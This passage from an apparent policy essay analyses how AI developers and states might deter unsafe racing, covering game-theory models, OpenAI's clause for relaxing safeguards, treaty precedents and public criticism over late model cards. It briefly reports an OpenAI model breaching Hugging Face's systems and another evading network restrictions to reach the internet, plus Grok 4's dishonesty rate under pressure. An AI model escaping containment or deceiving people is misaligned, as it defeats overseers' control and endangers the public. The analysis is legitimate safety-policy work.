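Language models may also follow the game poorly. Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Changing the prompt to describe the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points among the models they tested this way. If developers ever ask such models how to respond to a rival, the advice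 might depend more on the prompt than on anything the rival had done.

Pham and colleagues also used a version of the game for three to five players, in which answering one player's Unsafe move in kind also hurts players who kept to Safe. In a round where A plays Unsafe and B and C play Safe, A earns 1.71 and the other two earn 0.14 each. If B switches to Unsafe, A's earnings fall to 1.5 and B's rise to the same amount. C, which still plays Safe, earns nothing and falls behind two rivals instead of one.

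### A written condition for lowering safeguards

A developer can reduce doubt about its motives by publishing in advance what it would respond to and how. A conditional relaxation clause in a safety policy lets the developer lower its safeguards, or drop a pause, because of what rivals do. OpenAI introduced one in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the policy, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability level. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" level, safeguards are also required during development.

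The clause applies if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in the same area, such as cybersecurity, but only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

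Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided AI safety and security experts. OpenAI had earlier said that it wouldn't release any model posing more than a "medium" risk. Some experts praised the company for publishing the update voluntarily. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identified the level of assurance as a problem and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This also matters for the clause, because a rival that can't tell how much protection OpenAI requires today will struggle to judge what it would face if OpenAI required less.

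The wording lasted well into 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version on 1 September, when the company announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

The clause is vague as a threat. OpenAI promises to tell the public when it lowers its safeguards, but it doesn't promise to warn the offender. It says only that it "could adjust" its requirements, so it isn't committed to any response. A developer thinking about cutting corners learns that OpenAI might loosen its safeguards at some point after confirming the breach, by an amount OpenAI will choose.

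The conditions also limit how much the offender can lose. In the one-round example, A's payoff falls from 5 to 1 if B fully matches its corner-cutting. Suppose B drops only part of its safeguards and all the payoffs change in proportion. At the halfway point, A gets 3, the same as under mutual restraint. So even if B responds at once, it must go more than halfway before A is worse off than if both had kept their safeguards. By then, the harm to outsiders has risen from 4 to more than 7. A relaxation of that size seems unlikely to meet OpenAI's condition on overall risk.

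The conflict is smaller if A's system already creates nearly all the danger, because B could then relax its safeguards a lot without adding much danger. But B would still need stronger safeguards than A, so A would keep some of its advantage.

That last condition gives the clause one clear advantage over racing back. If several developers adopted the same clause, it would let each lower its safeguards towards the offender's level but not below it. They might all end up close to that level, though, and outsiders would then face most of the danger of a full race.

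All this makes the clause more useful as a permission than as a deterrent. It lets OpenAI keep up with a less careful rival without breaking its own policy, and the duties to confirm and acknowledge make it harder to use a rival as a pretext. A rival's conduct can also affect a release less visibly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, considers the risk from other developers' deployed models whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't attach the three conditions to that judgement.

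### Whether one firm's restraint reduces the risk

OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that a careless rival could raise the danger for everyone and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". If OpenAI's model refuses to help someone with a cyberattack, that person can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent little harm but still take up the company's time and money.

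The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. Suppose a group of attackers will use any capable model they can get, and A's unprotected model gives them a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If a second model wouldn't help them, the chance stays at 10% when B releases an equally unprotected one. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each model adds its own risk. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, B's model raises the total from 10% to 19%, and B's safeguards would have prevented almost as much harm as A's.

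OpenAI's framework treats malicious users and misaligned models that cause harm on their own as separate problems that need different safeguards, but its clause on rivals covers both without distinguishing them. Use of the clause then depends on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, even though it has a commercial reason to say yes.

Even for misuse, the defence holds only if the two models are close substitutes. If B's model is more capable, cheaper or easier to use than A's, releasing it without safeguards adds danger beyond what A's model created, even though A went first.

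### What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in the second half of 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

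On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By mid-November it was also holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

In its August account, OpenAI did not make the pause conditional on what rivals did. The company was responding to what its own models had done, so it had its own reasons to slow down. These pauses therefore show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for a few weeks without a promise from anyone else. They are poor evidence of what it would do if a rival cut corners and its own systems had caused no trouble.

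Anthropic slowed down too, with the six-week delay to its next model's pretraining, but it said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Neither company presented its slowdown as a response to the other's. From outside, it would be hard to tell whether two developers were quietly rewarding each other's restraint or just happened to become more cautious in the same months.

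A rival that took advantage of a pause would be just as hard to spot. Eleven days or two weeks is short compared with the time it takes to train and test a model, so a product launched in that period mostly reflects earlier decisions. A rival's decision to shorten its testing or bring forward a training run would be better evidence, but competitors mostly can't see those decisions.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI said it had to decide on its pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. If so, OpenAI also could not have used its own clause, which requires it to confirm that a rival's safeguards fall short.

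OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. They left open how to enforce the limits. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs, and outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

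## Choosing penalties that slow the offender instead of speeding up the punisher

Governments face much the same problem with air pollution as AI developers face with safety. Cutting pollution is costly, each government would rather leave it to the others, and no court can force any of them to do it. If one country pollutes, the easiest response for the others is to pollute too. Environmental treaties are therefore the closest precedent outside AI for replacing that response with a targeted penalty.

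### Treaties that punish polluters by polluting

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) built two models of treaties that no third party can enforce. In one, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of non-members all depend on each other. In the other, countries deal with each other indefinitely, and the only punishments allowed are those they wouldn't agree to call off once they were due. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty does little better than no treaty.

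In models of this kind, members punish a country for leaving by reducing their own pollution less. This is a weakness because, according to *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which borrows the idea for infectious diseases, the members also punish themselves.

In an example with invented numbers, cutting pollution costs a country 3 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If five countries all cut, each ends up with 2. If one cheats, the other four could punish it by polluting for a round while the cheat alone cuts its pollution as a penance, but they would get only 1 each. They would each get 2 by forgiving the cheat at once, so they forgive, and the cheat can predict this. With four countries in total, forgiving and punishing are both worth 1 to each punisher, so the threat is just credible.

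If the cut cost 199 instead of 3, the same reasoning would support a treaty among 200 countries, but each would gain only 1 from it. A treaty that relies on polluting back can therefore be large only if its members gain little from it. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) proves a similar result for a more general model. Only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that number depends on the problem and can be fewer than three or as many as 200.

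European governments have tried a mild version of the threat. Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that they offered at the Kyoto climate talks to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same. The others refused, and Europe settled for 8%. A European carbon and energy tax proposed in 1992 on similar terms also failed. The only penalty for refusing these offers was a little more European pollution, which would have harmed Europe as well.

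The Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that came out of those talks, had a penalty that offenders were supposed to impose on themselves. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes in 2008–12 had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it also had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could hold out for a generous one, or exceed the limit again and carry the penalty forward.

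Members could also suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits. Barrett doubted that they would, at least in some important cases, because excluding a large seller would raise prices for countries that needed permits, and excluding a large buyer would lower prices for countries that sold them.

Trade disputes offer a better model. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to take effect in December 2003.

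Barrett writes that such retaliation harms only its target, which slightly overstates the case because European buyers would have paid more for American goods. Still, the EU clearly thought the threat was worth making. Even a credible penalty can fail to deter if it comes too late, and Barrett suspects that the United States broke the rules in the first place because retaliation takes so long.

### How the Montreal Protocol made its threat credible

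The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. Its members threatened to stop trading with countries that stayed out, rather than to produce more CFCs themselves.

The original version of the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4* required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. A ban on products containing the chemicals was to follow. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and to stop offering new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports that would help non-members produce them. The amended version sets the date of the first import ban at 1 January 1990 and adds separate bans for other groups of chemicals.

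The limits on technology and export support didn't apply to equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or to the development of substitutes, so members could punish a country without withholding what it needed to behave better. Anyone designing a penalty for AI developers could copy these exceptions. For example, a developer that stopped doing business with a careless rival could keep sharing safety methods with it.

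The other exception covered non-members that followed the rules anyway. Members could keep importing from such a country if they found it in full compliance and it had supplied the required data. The penalty therefore depended on what a country did, and a country could avoid it without joining.

The threat to ban trade was credible because members would gain by carrying it out. If they cut their own production but kept importing, factories outside the treaty could expand to supply them. Members would then lose business while doing little for the ozone layer. A trade ban would prevent this problem, which is called leakage. According to Barrett, the threat was believable enough that members never had to impose the restrictions.

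The treaty's drafters also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Experts judged this impractical, and the members never adopted it. A penalty for skipping safety tests could face the same problem, because the finished model may not show how its developer tested it.

The treaty was a success. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* describes how an agreement negotiated by 24 countries in 1987 grew to include every member of the United Nations, with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2010. But the trade ban was only one reason for this. Barrett points out that ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. Rich countries had also paid $2.27 billion by July 2007 into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs.

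He doubted that a broad trade ban would work as well for climate change. Punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and countries that regard a treaty as unfair may retaliate. Members that fear a penalty may also weaken the rules to avoid ever incurring it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, add that linking trade to a shared problem creates, at best, a coordination game, in which a country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

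### What a targeted penalty costs the punisher

In the one-round example, suppose that developer B can pay 0.5 to impose a penalty of 3 on developer A after A skimps alone.

| B's response | A's payoff | B's payoff | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Racing back | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Targeted penalty | 2 | −0.5 | 4 |

The penalty leaves A with less than the 3 it would get from restraint and adds no danger. But imposing it leaves B worse off than racing back or doing nothing would, so the threat isn't credible in a single round.

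Over many rounds it can be. Suppose that one penalty brings A back to restraint for good, while racing back starts an endless race. Punishing is then at least as good for B when

−0.5 + 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), and therefore δ ≥ 3/7.

That is about 0.43, a little less than the discount factor of 1/2 required for a grim trigger to deter A. If the two developers are equally patient, B would find the penalty worth imposing whenever the grim trigger would have worked, provided that A then returns to restraint. If A took the penalty and kept skimping, B would have to keep losing 0.5 every round, and racing back would soon look better.

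The Montreal members avoided this problem by choosing a penalty that also protected them. If B's penalty won back business worth 2 that A had taken, B would end the round with 1.5 and would prefer the penalty to racing back, even if the two developers never met again.

### A model in which punishers give up speed

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) modelled a race in which a safe developer can slow an unsafe one by giving up some of its own speed. They suggest that real developers could do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to share and collaborate. The model contains no data on real firms and shows only what follows from certain assumptions about penalties.

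The rules are much like those of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, with the same speeds of 1 and 1.5 steps per round and the same risk that an unsafe winner loses everything. But in the main example, two developers race over 100 steps for a prize of 10,000, and this prize matters far more than the small payments each round. Let *q* be the probability of disaster for a developer that is unsafe throughout.

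The model has a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs. Now and then, one copies another that earns more, rather than calculating what to do. For a large population, Han and colleagues compare two strategies by which earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to use either.

Leaving out the small payments, two safe developers finish in 100 rounds and split the prize, which gives each 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and expect 75(1 − *q*) each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one expects 150(1 − *q*), and the safe one gets nothing. These payoffs create three zones:

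- When *q* is below 0.33, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, and unsafe development spreads.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, but unsafe development still spreads because it beats safe opponents.
- Above 0.78, safe development spreads without any help.

Developers have a reason to want a penalty only in the middle zone, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Risk in the low-risk zone is low only compared with the other zones, since the probability of disaster there can be nearly one in three.

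Copying the rival's last move doesn't shrink the dilemma zone, because the copier still loses the prize by half a step, as in the experiment. With the small payments included, copying lowers an unsafe rival's average earnings from 152.4 to 152.0 per round, before allowing for disaster. That loss, about 0.3%, is too small to deter anyone.

Fines on current income are no more effective. Han and colleagues report that their results hold even if an unsafe developer has some chance each round of being caught and losing all of that round's earnings. Against a safe rival, those earnings are only 2.4 of its average payoff of 152.4 per round, and the rest is its share of the prize, averaged over the race. When one prize is worth far more than everything else, a penalty has to change who wins it or when.

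Suppose, then, that a safe developer responds to an unsafe move by lowering both developers' speeds by the same amount, *x*, in every later round. The offender still wins, but it needs more rounds. If *W* is the number of steps and *s* the unsafe speed, the offender finishes after *r* = (*W* − *x*)/(*s* − *x*) rounds. With a large prize *B*, punishers do better than unsafe developers when

B/(2W) > (1 − q)[sB/(2W) + B/r].

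The left side is what a punisher earns against another safe developer, since it gets almost nothing against an unsafe one. The right side adds what an unsafe developer earns against another unsafe developer to what it earns against a punisher. Multiplying both sides by 2*W*/*B* gives

1 > (1 − q)(s + 2W/r), and therefore q > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

With *W* = 100, *s* = 1.5 and a cut of 0.75, *r* is about 132 and the threshold is about 0.67. The table applies the formula to other cuts.

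| Speed each developer loses | Punisher's speed | Offender's speed | Rounds until the offender wins | Disaster risk above which punishers do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 132 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | never | 0.33 |

A penalty can therefore help even when it costs the punisher as much speed as the offender. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it costs the punisher much less than the target. They conclude that a punisher should slow the offender as much as possible. (They also write that a smaller *r* makes the condition easier to meet, but the formula implies the opposite.)

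The result depends heavily on how the model calculates payoffs. In every row except the last, the offender still takes the whole prize and the punisher gets almost none of it. The penalty works only because the model averages earnings per round, so a prize that takes twice as long to win is worth half as much. The penalty would hardly deter a developer that cares mainly about finishing first.

Real developers are also unlikely to accept the outcomes in the last rows just to punish another developer. A punisher with negative speed is destroying its own past work, and in the bottom row neither developer ever finishes.

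The willingness to punish also doesn't last. Once everyone is safe, punishers and ordinary safe developers earn the same, because there is nobody left to punish. Punishers can then dwindle by chance until unsafe developers meet enough non-punishing opponents to spread again. The population repeats this cycle in the part of the dilemma zone where punishment works.

### When a penalty works too well

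A penalty that slows the offender much more than the punisher can change who wins the race. If the punisher gives up 0.3 in speed and the offender loses 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the offender at 0.5, so the punisher wins after about 142 rounds. It earns about 70 per round, compared with 50 for a safe developer that shares the prize.

Punishment then spreads at any level of risk, even where Han and colleagues think it shouldn't. At a disaster risk of 10%, two unsafe developers can expect to earn 67.5 each per round, compared with 50 each for two safe ones, yet punishers drive the unsafe developers out. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because it reduces innovation that would have left the developers better off on average.

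That judgement considers only whether developers are better off, because in the model a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Suppose a disaster also caused the public a loss equal to the prize. Two unsafe developers would produce more total value than two safe ones only if the risk were below 1 in 6, instead of 1 in 3. If the public lost ten times the prize, the limit would be about 3%. Much of what counts as over-punishment in the model would then be justified.

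A more serious worry is that an effective penalty also benefits a developer that uses it against a safe rival. With the same numbers, the penalty would stop the rival, and the punisher would take the whole prize and again earn about 70 instead of 50. Han and colleagues exclude this by letting only safe developers punish, and only in response to unsafe moves, but they acknowledge that real developers might interfere with a competitor just to get ahead. The less a penalty sets back the punisher and the more it sets back the target, the more important it is that someone other than the punisher confirms the offence.

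Rewards avoid some of these problems. In the same model, a safe developer can give up some speed to make another safe developer faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If the giver loses *a* and the receiver gains *g*, rewarders do better than unsafe developers when

q > 1 − (1 + g − a)/(3s).

A reward therefore helps only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses. With *a* = 1.5 and *g* = 3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. Safe developers that accept rewards without giving any always earn more than those that give them, so rewarders stay rare. But they help safe development spread before they disappear.

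In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues find that punishment reduces unsafe development at least as well as rewards do, unless the rewards are both large and very efficient. In the low-risk zone, strong penalties can suppress unsafe development, whereas rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high. This advice is again based only on the developers' losses. If outsiders could lose far more than the developers, uncertainty about the risk would be a weaker reason to avoid penalties.

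The model also simplifies conditions that would matter to a real punisher. In it, developers see every unsafe move after one round, all safe developers are equally fast, and the offender never retaliates. Developers can choose only safe or unsafe, though Han and colleagues suggest adding an option in between.

### Punishing only broken pledges

One way to avoid punishing acceptable risks is to punish only developers that promised not to take them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such promises to the same race. Before the race starts, each developer can pledge to play safe throughout, and the pledges bind only if both developers make them. A developer that breaks a binding pledge loses speed, but one that refuses to pledge can play unsafe without that penalty.

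When developers can sign pledges, the most common strategy depends on the risk. When the risk is low, most developers refuse to sign and play unsafe, which is the best result for the developers as a group. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, most sign, keep their word and punish those who don't. At higher risks, most play safe without any pledge. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers continue to sign and then play unsafe.

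The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalty without any loss to the developers that kept their pledge. Han and colleagues also suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation could serve as a penalty.

Pledges would make an offence easier to define, because a developer that had promised a particular test before release couldn't easily claim that nobody expected it to run one. The White House accord is also a pledge, but it has no penalty.

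But this scheme still involves racing back, because the developers that sign and punish also play unsafe against anyone who refuses to sign. A refuser therefore can't exploit them, which is why refusing is no longer worthwhile in the dilemma zone. A variant in the appendix gives similar results, but its punishers also play unsafe when the other side won't sign. In the model, a targeted penalty can deal with broken promises, but for developers that never promise anything, the scheme still relies on the threat of racing back, with the same danger to outsiders.

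### Sabotage

The most extreme penalty would be to stop the offender's project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this as a deterrent between states and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The argument starts with what a state would fear if a rival came close to building AI far more capable than people. The rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the system. Either outcome could threaten other states' survival, so they would have strong reasons to stop the project. They would also have the means, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Their options range from spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run to open attacks on power supplies or data centres. If every state expects such a response, none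 gains by trying to get far ahead.

Sabotage avoids several of the problems with racing back. It slows the offender's project, doesn't require anyone else to skimp on safety, and can burden the attacker much less than it harms the target. A state that believed its survival was at stake might well carry out a threat of sabotage. In Han and colleagues' model, sabotage corresponds to the extreme case in which a penalty reduces the offender's speed to zero or destroys work already done.

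The main objection is that an attack could escalate into war, adding to the danger outsiders already face from AI. The attacker may intend a limited penalty, but the state under attack may see an act of war and respond in kind or with something worse. The offence is also poorly defined, because AI improves by degrees, much of the work is secret, and the same data centre can train a medical model one month and a weapons model the next. A state unsure of its rival's progress might attack too early, and a state that expected an attack might speed up its project or move it to a hidden, better protected site.

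Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make clear in advance which projects they would attack and how the response would escalate. They also favour building data centres far from cities and being more open about them. These steps would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but they would do less to prevent retaliation by a state that understood the threat.

Companies can't lawfully use this deterrent. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage someone else's computers intentionally and without authorisation. The act exempts authorised law-enforcement and intelligence work, but not companies acting against a dangerous rival. Burning down a data centre or cutting its power lines is also a crime. A deterrent works only if the rival knows about it, so a company would have to let its rival know that it was prepared to commit a crime. That would give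 regulators and customers good reason to treat the company as the greater danger.

### A first comparison

Developers and the people around them can lawfully put pressure on an offender in at least four ways. They can criticise it in public, leave it or refuse to join it, report it to regulators, or withhold access, partnerships and supplies. The table compares these penalties with racing back on the five tests. The entries for racing back follow from the models and examples so far. The others are hypotheses to check against what happened when people tried each penalty.

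| Response | Outweighs the gain? | Would the punisher do it? | Spares outsiders? | Falls mainly on the offender? | Can it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing back | Sometimes, if the breach comes to light soon | Usually, unless it adds too much danger for the punisher | No, if each careless developer adds its own danger | No, careful rivals suffer too | With difficulty once the race is under way |
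| Public criticism | Doubtful unless customers, investors or staff act on it | Probably, since it costs little | Yes | Yes, if the accusation is true | Partly, since a reputation recovers slowly |
| Departures and refusals to join | Possibly, if the people are hard to replace | Uncertain, since they give up pay and influence | Unclear, if the people who leave are those who did the safety work | Yes | Slowly, since few may return |
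| Reports to regulators | Yes, where a law provides for heavy penalties | Reporting is likely, but the regulator must also act | Yes | Yes, if the regulator establishes the facts | Yes, if the regulator sets clear terms |
| Withheld access, partnerships or supplies | Possibly, if the offender has no good substitute | Doubtful when the offender is a valuable customer | Mostly | Mostly, though the offender's own customers may lose service | Yes, by restoring the supply |

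## Using public criticism

Public criticism takes little effort. A safety researcher can accuse a rival company in a few minutes, without a lawyer or an ally and without slowing their own company down. But the accusation doesn't harm the rival until someone the rival depends on acts on it.

Those people are mainly customers, investors, job candidates and legislators. They have to hear the accusation, believe it and care enough to act. In the one-round example, only an expected loss of more than 2 deters developer A. If A thinks each of these three steps has a 50% chance of happening, it expects criticism to hurt it with a probability of 1 in 8. The loss would have to exceed 16, which is more than A earns in five rounds of mutual restraint. If each step had an 80% chance, a loss of about 4 would be enough.

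It is often unclear whether the last step has happened. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that some models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear from the staff directly. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price the same day, but the article doesn't show that the warnings caused the fall.

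### What a usable accusation contains

A critic makes an accusation usable by naming the commitment or norm that the developer broke, saying when the developer broke it, citing evidence that others can check, and proposing a remedy. Naming the commitment shows that the critic didn't invent the standard for this accusation, and giving the date lets people compare the promise with what the developer had done by then. If the evidence is easy to check, people don't have to trust the critic. When the critic proposes a remedy, the developer knows how to end the criticism.

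In July 2025, a critic of Elon Musk's company xAI could have written: "In May 2024 xAI promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and has published no safety results for it. It should publish Grok 4's results within two weeks, and later models' results on the day of release." The actual critics said some of this, but also made a claim they couldn't prove.

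### The dispute over Grok 4

xAI presented Grok 4 a day after its chatbot had made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). There was no system card, also known as a model card, which is the report where a developer describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, but had not publicly agreed to the White House commitments of 2023. The Seoul promise was therefore the firmer basis for a complaint.

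Two researchers at rival companies complained on X. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, Al-Sibai quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI calling the affair "completely irresponsible". Barak pointed out that xAI had published no system card and no results from tests for dangerous capabilities, and said it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. He conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, but wrote that they at least do something to assess safety before release and document what they find, whereas "xAI does not".

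Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Anyone could confirm that xAI had published no card, but Marks claimed that it had done nothing, which Hendrycks could deny because only insiders knew whether the company had run tests.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in its main refusal test, even when the requests included tricks meant to get round the safeguards. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie, it was dishonest 43% of the time. On questions about practical virology, it scored 60% or 71%, depending on the version, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI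 had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. It ran no radiological or nuclear tests, arguing that governments restrict the relevant information and materials.

The delay mattered because, for six weeks, people had been using a model that outscored experts in virology while xAI had not published its test results. But the card didn't settle the argument between Marks and Hendrycks. It covers the versions available in August, including written instructions that xAI had added to make the model refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't show which tests the company had run before 9 July. xAI did state in its September *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it had evaluated that model before release.

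The criticism may have led xAI to publish the first card sooner, and that card supplied much of what Barak and Marks had found missing. xAI published cards for later models too, including the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. However, the MechaHitler scandal had drawn attention to the company anyway. The European Union's legal duties for developers of general-purpose models also took effect on 2 August, and xAI mentions EU customers in its card. If Hendrycks was right about the tests, xAI may have intended to publish the results all along.

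Even if the criticism deserves all the credit for the document, Grok 4 stayed on the market and xAI kept whatever it had gained by launching early. The accompanying safety framework also set a low standard. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch objected that xAI would accept any dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test AI Lab Watch considered almost irrelevant to catastrophic misalignment. Grok 4's rate was 43%, low enough to pass.

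### Google's late card and a repeat in 2026

Google had faced a similar complaint after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called this one of the most irresponsible releases in recent memory. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed the pledges the release seemed to break, which Google had made at the White House, to the G7 and in Seoul. Google told them on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming".

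Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager" and thought that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might be holding back results until the full release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller report once the final version was available to everyone. Because Google had labelled the model a "preview", it had some room to argue about when its duty to report began, even though it was already offering the model widely to US college students.

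In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that dealt with this ambiguity. They named the Seoul commitments and the March release, and criticised the short card for its lack of detail about outside testing. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that they asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
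- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable
- name the outside testers and say when they did their tests.

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. It had not answered direct questions about government testing in April, so by August the public had new information. The letter could not have prompted Google's longer report, which came out in June. Google launched the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for its card. Publishing the card at launch fits the lawmakers' request, but Google had other reasons to publish on time, including the new European rules.

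xAI's improvement was less steady. In April 2026 it published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers both malicious use and loss of control. Three months later it released Grok 4.5 under its new name, SpaceXAI, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. Handy AI's *Model Drop* noted that the model had no card at launch. The software engineer Addy Osmani praised the engineering but asked the company to publish its safeguards and governance.

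SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* appeared within a week. The company said the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities to show where it was most useful. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gave more prominence to safety, with sections on refusals, honesty and weapons-related risks.

| Model | Launch | Date on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About three weeks |
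| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Six days |

The shorter delay in 2026 is an improvement, but the earlier criticism hadn't stopped the company from launching without a card. That is unsurprising if the only consequence is having to publish one later. Late publication also leaves customers without the results when they first decide whether to use the model.

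### Measuring the effect of criticism

These cases can't show how much criticism changes behaviour, because the companies also faced other pressures each time, most obviously from the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, notes that five large companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Companies that disclose more after public criticism could therefore mostly be preparing for those deadlines.

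A better test would need many firms and a fixed rule for which ones to name. Suppose a workplace safety agency publicised only violations with fines above a certain amount. A researcher could compare later accidents at firms fined just above and just below that amount, since these firms should otherwise be similar. The researcher would also have to check nearby firms, because a company may improve after seeing a neighbour named.

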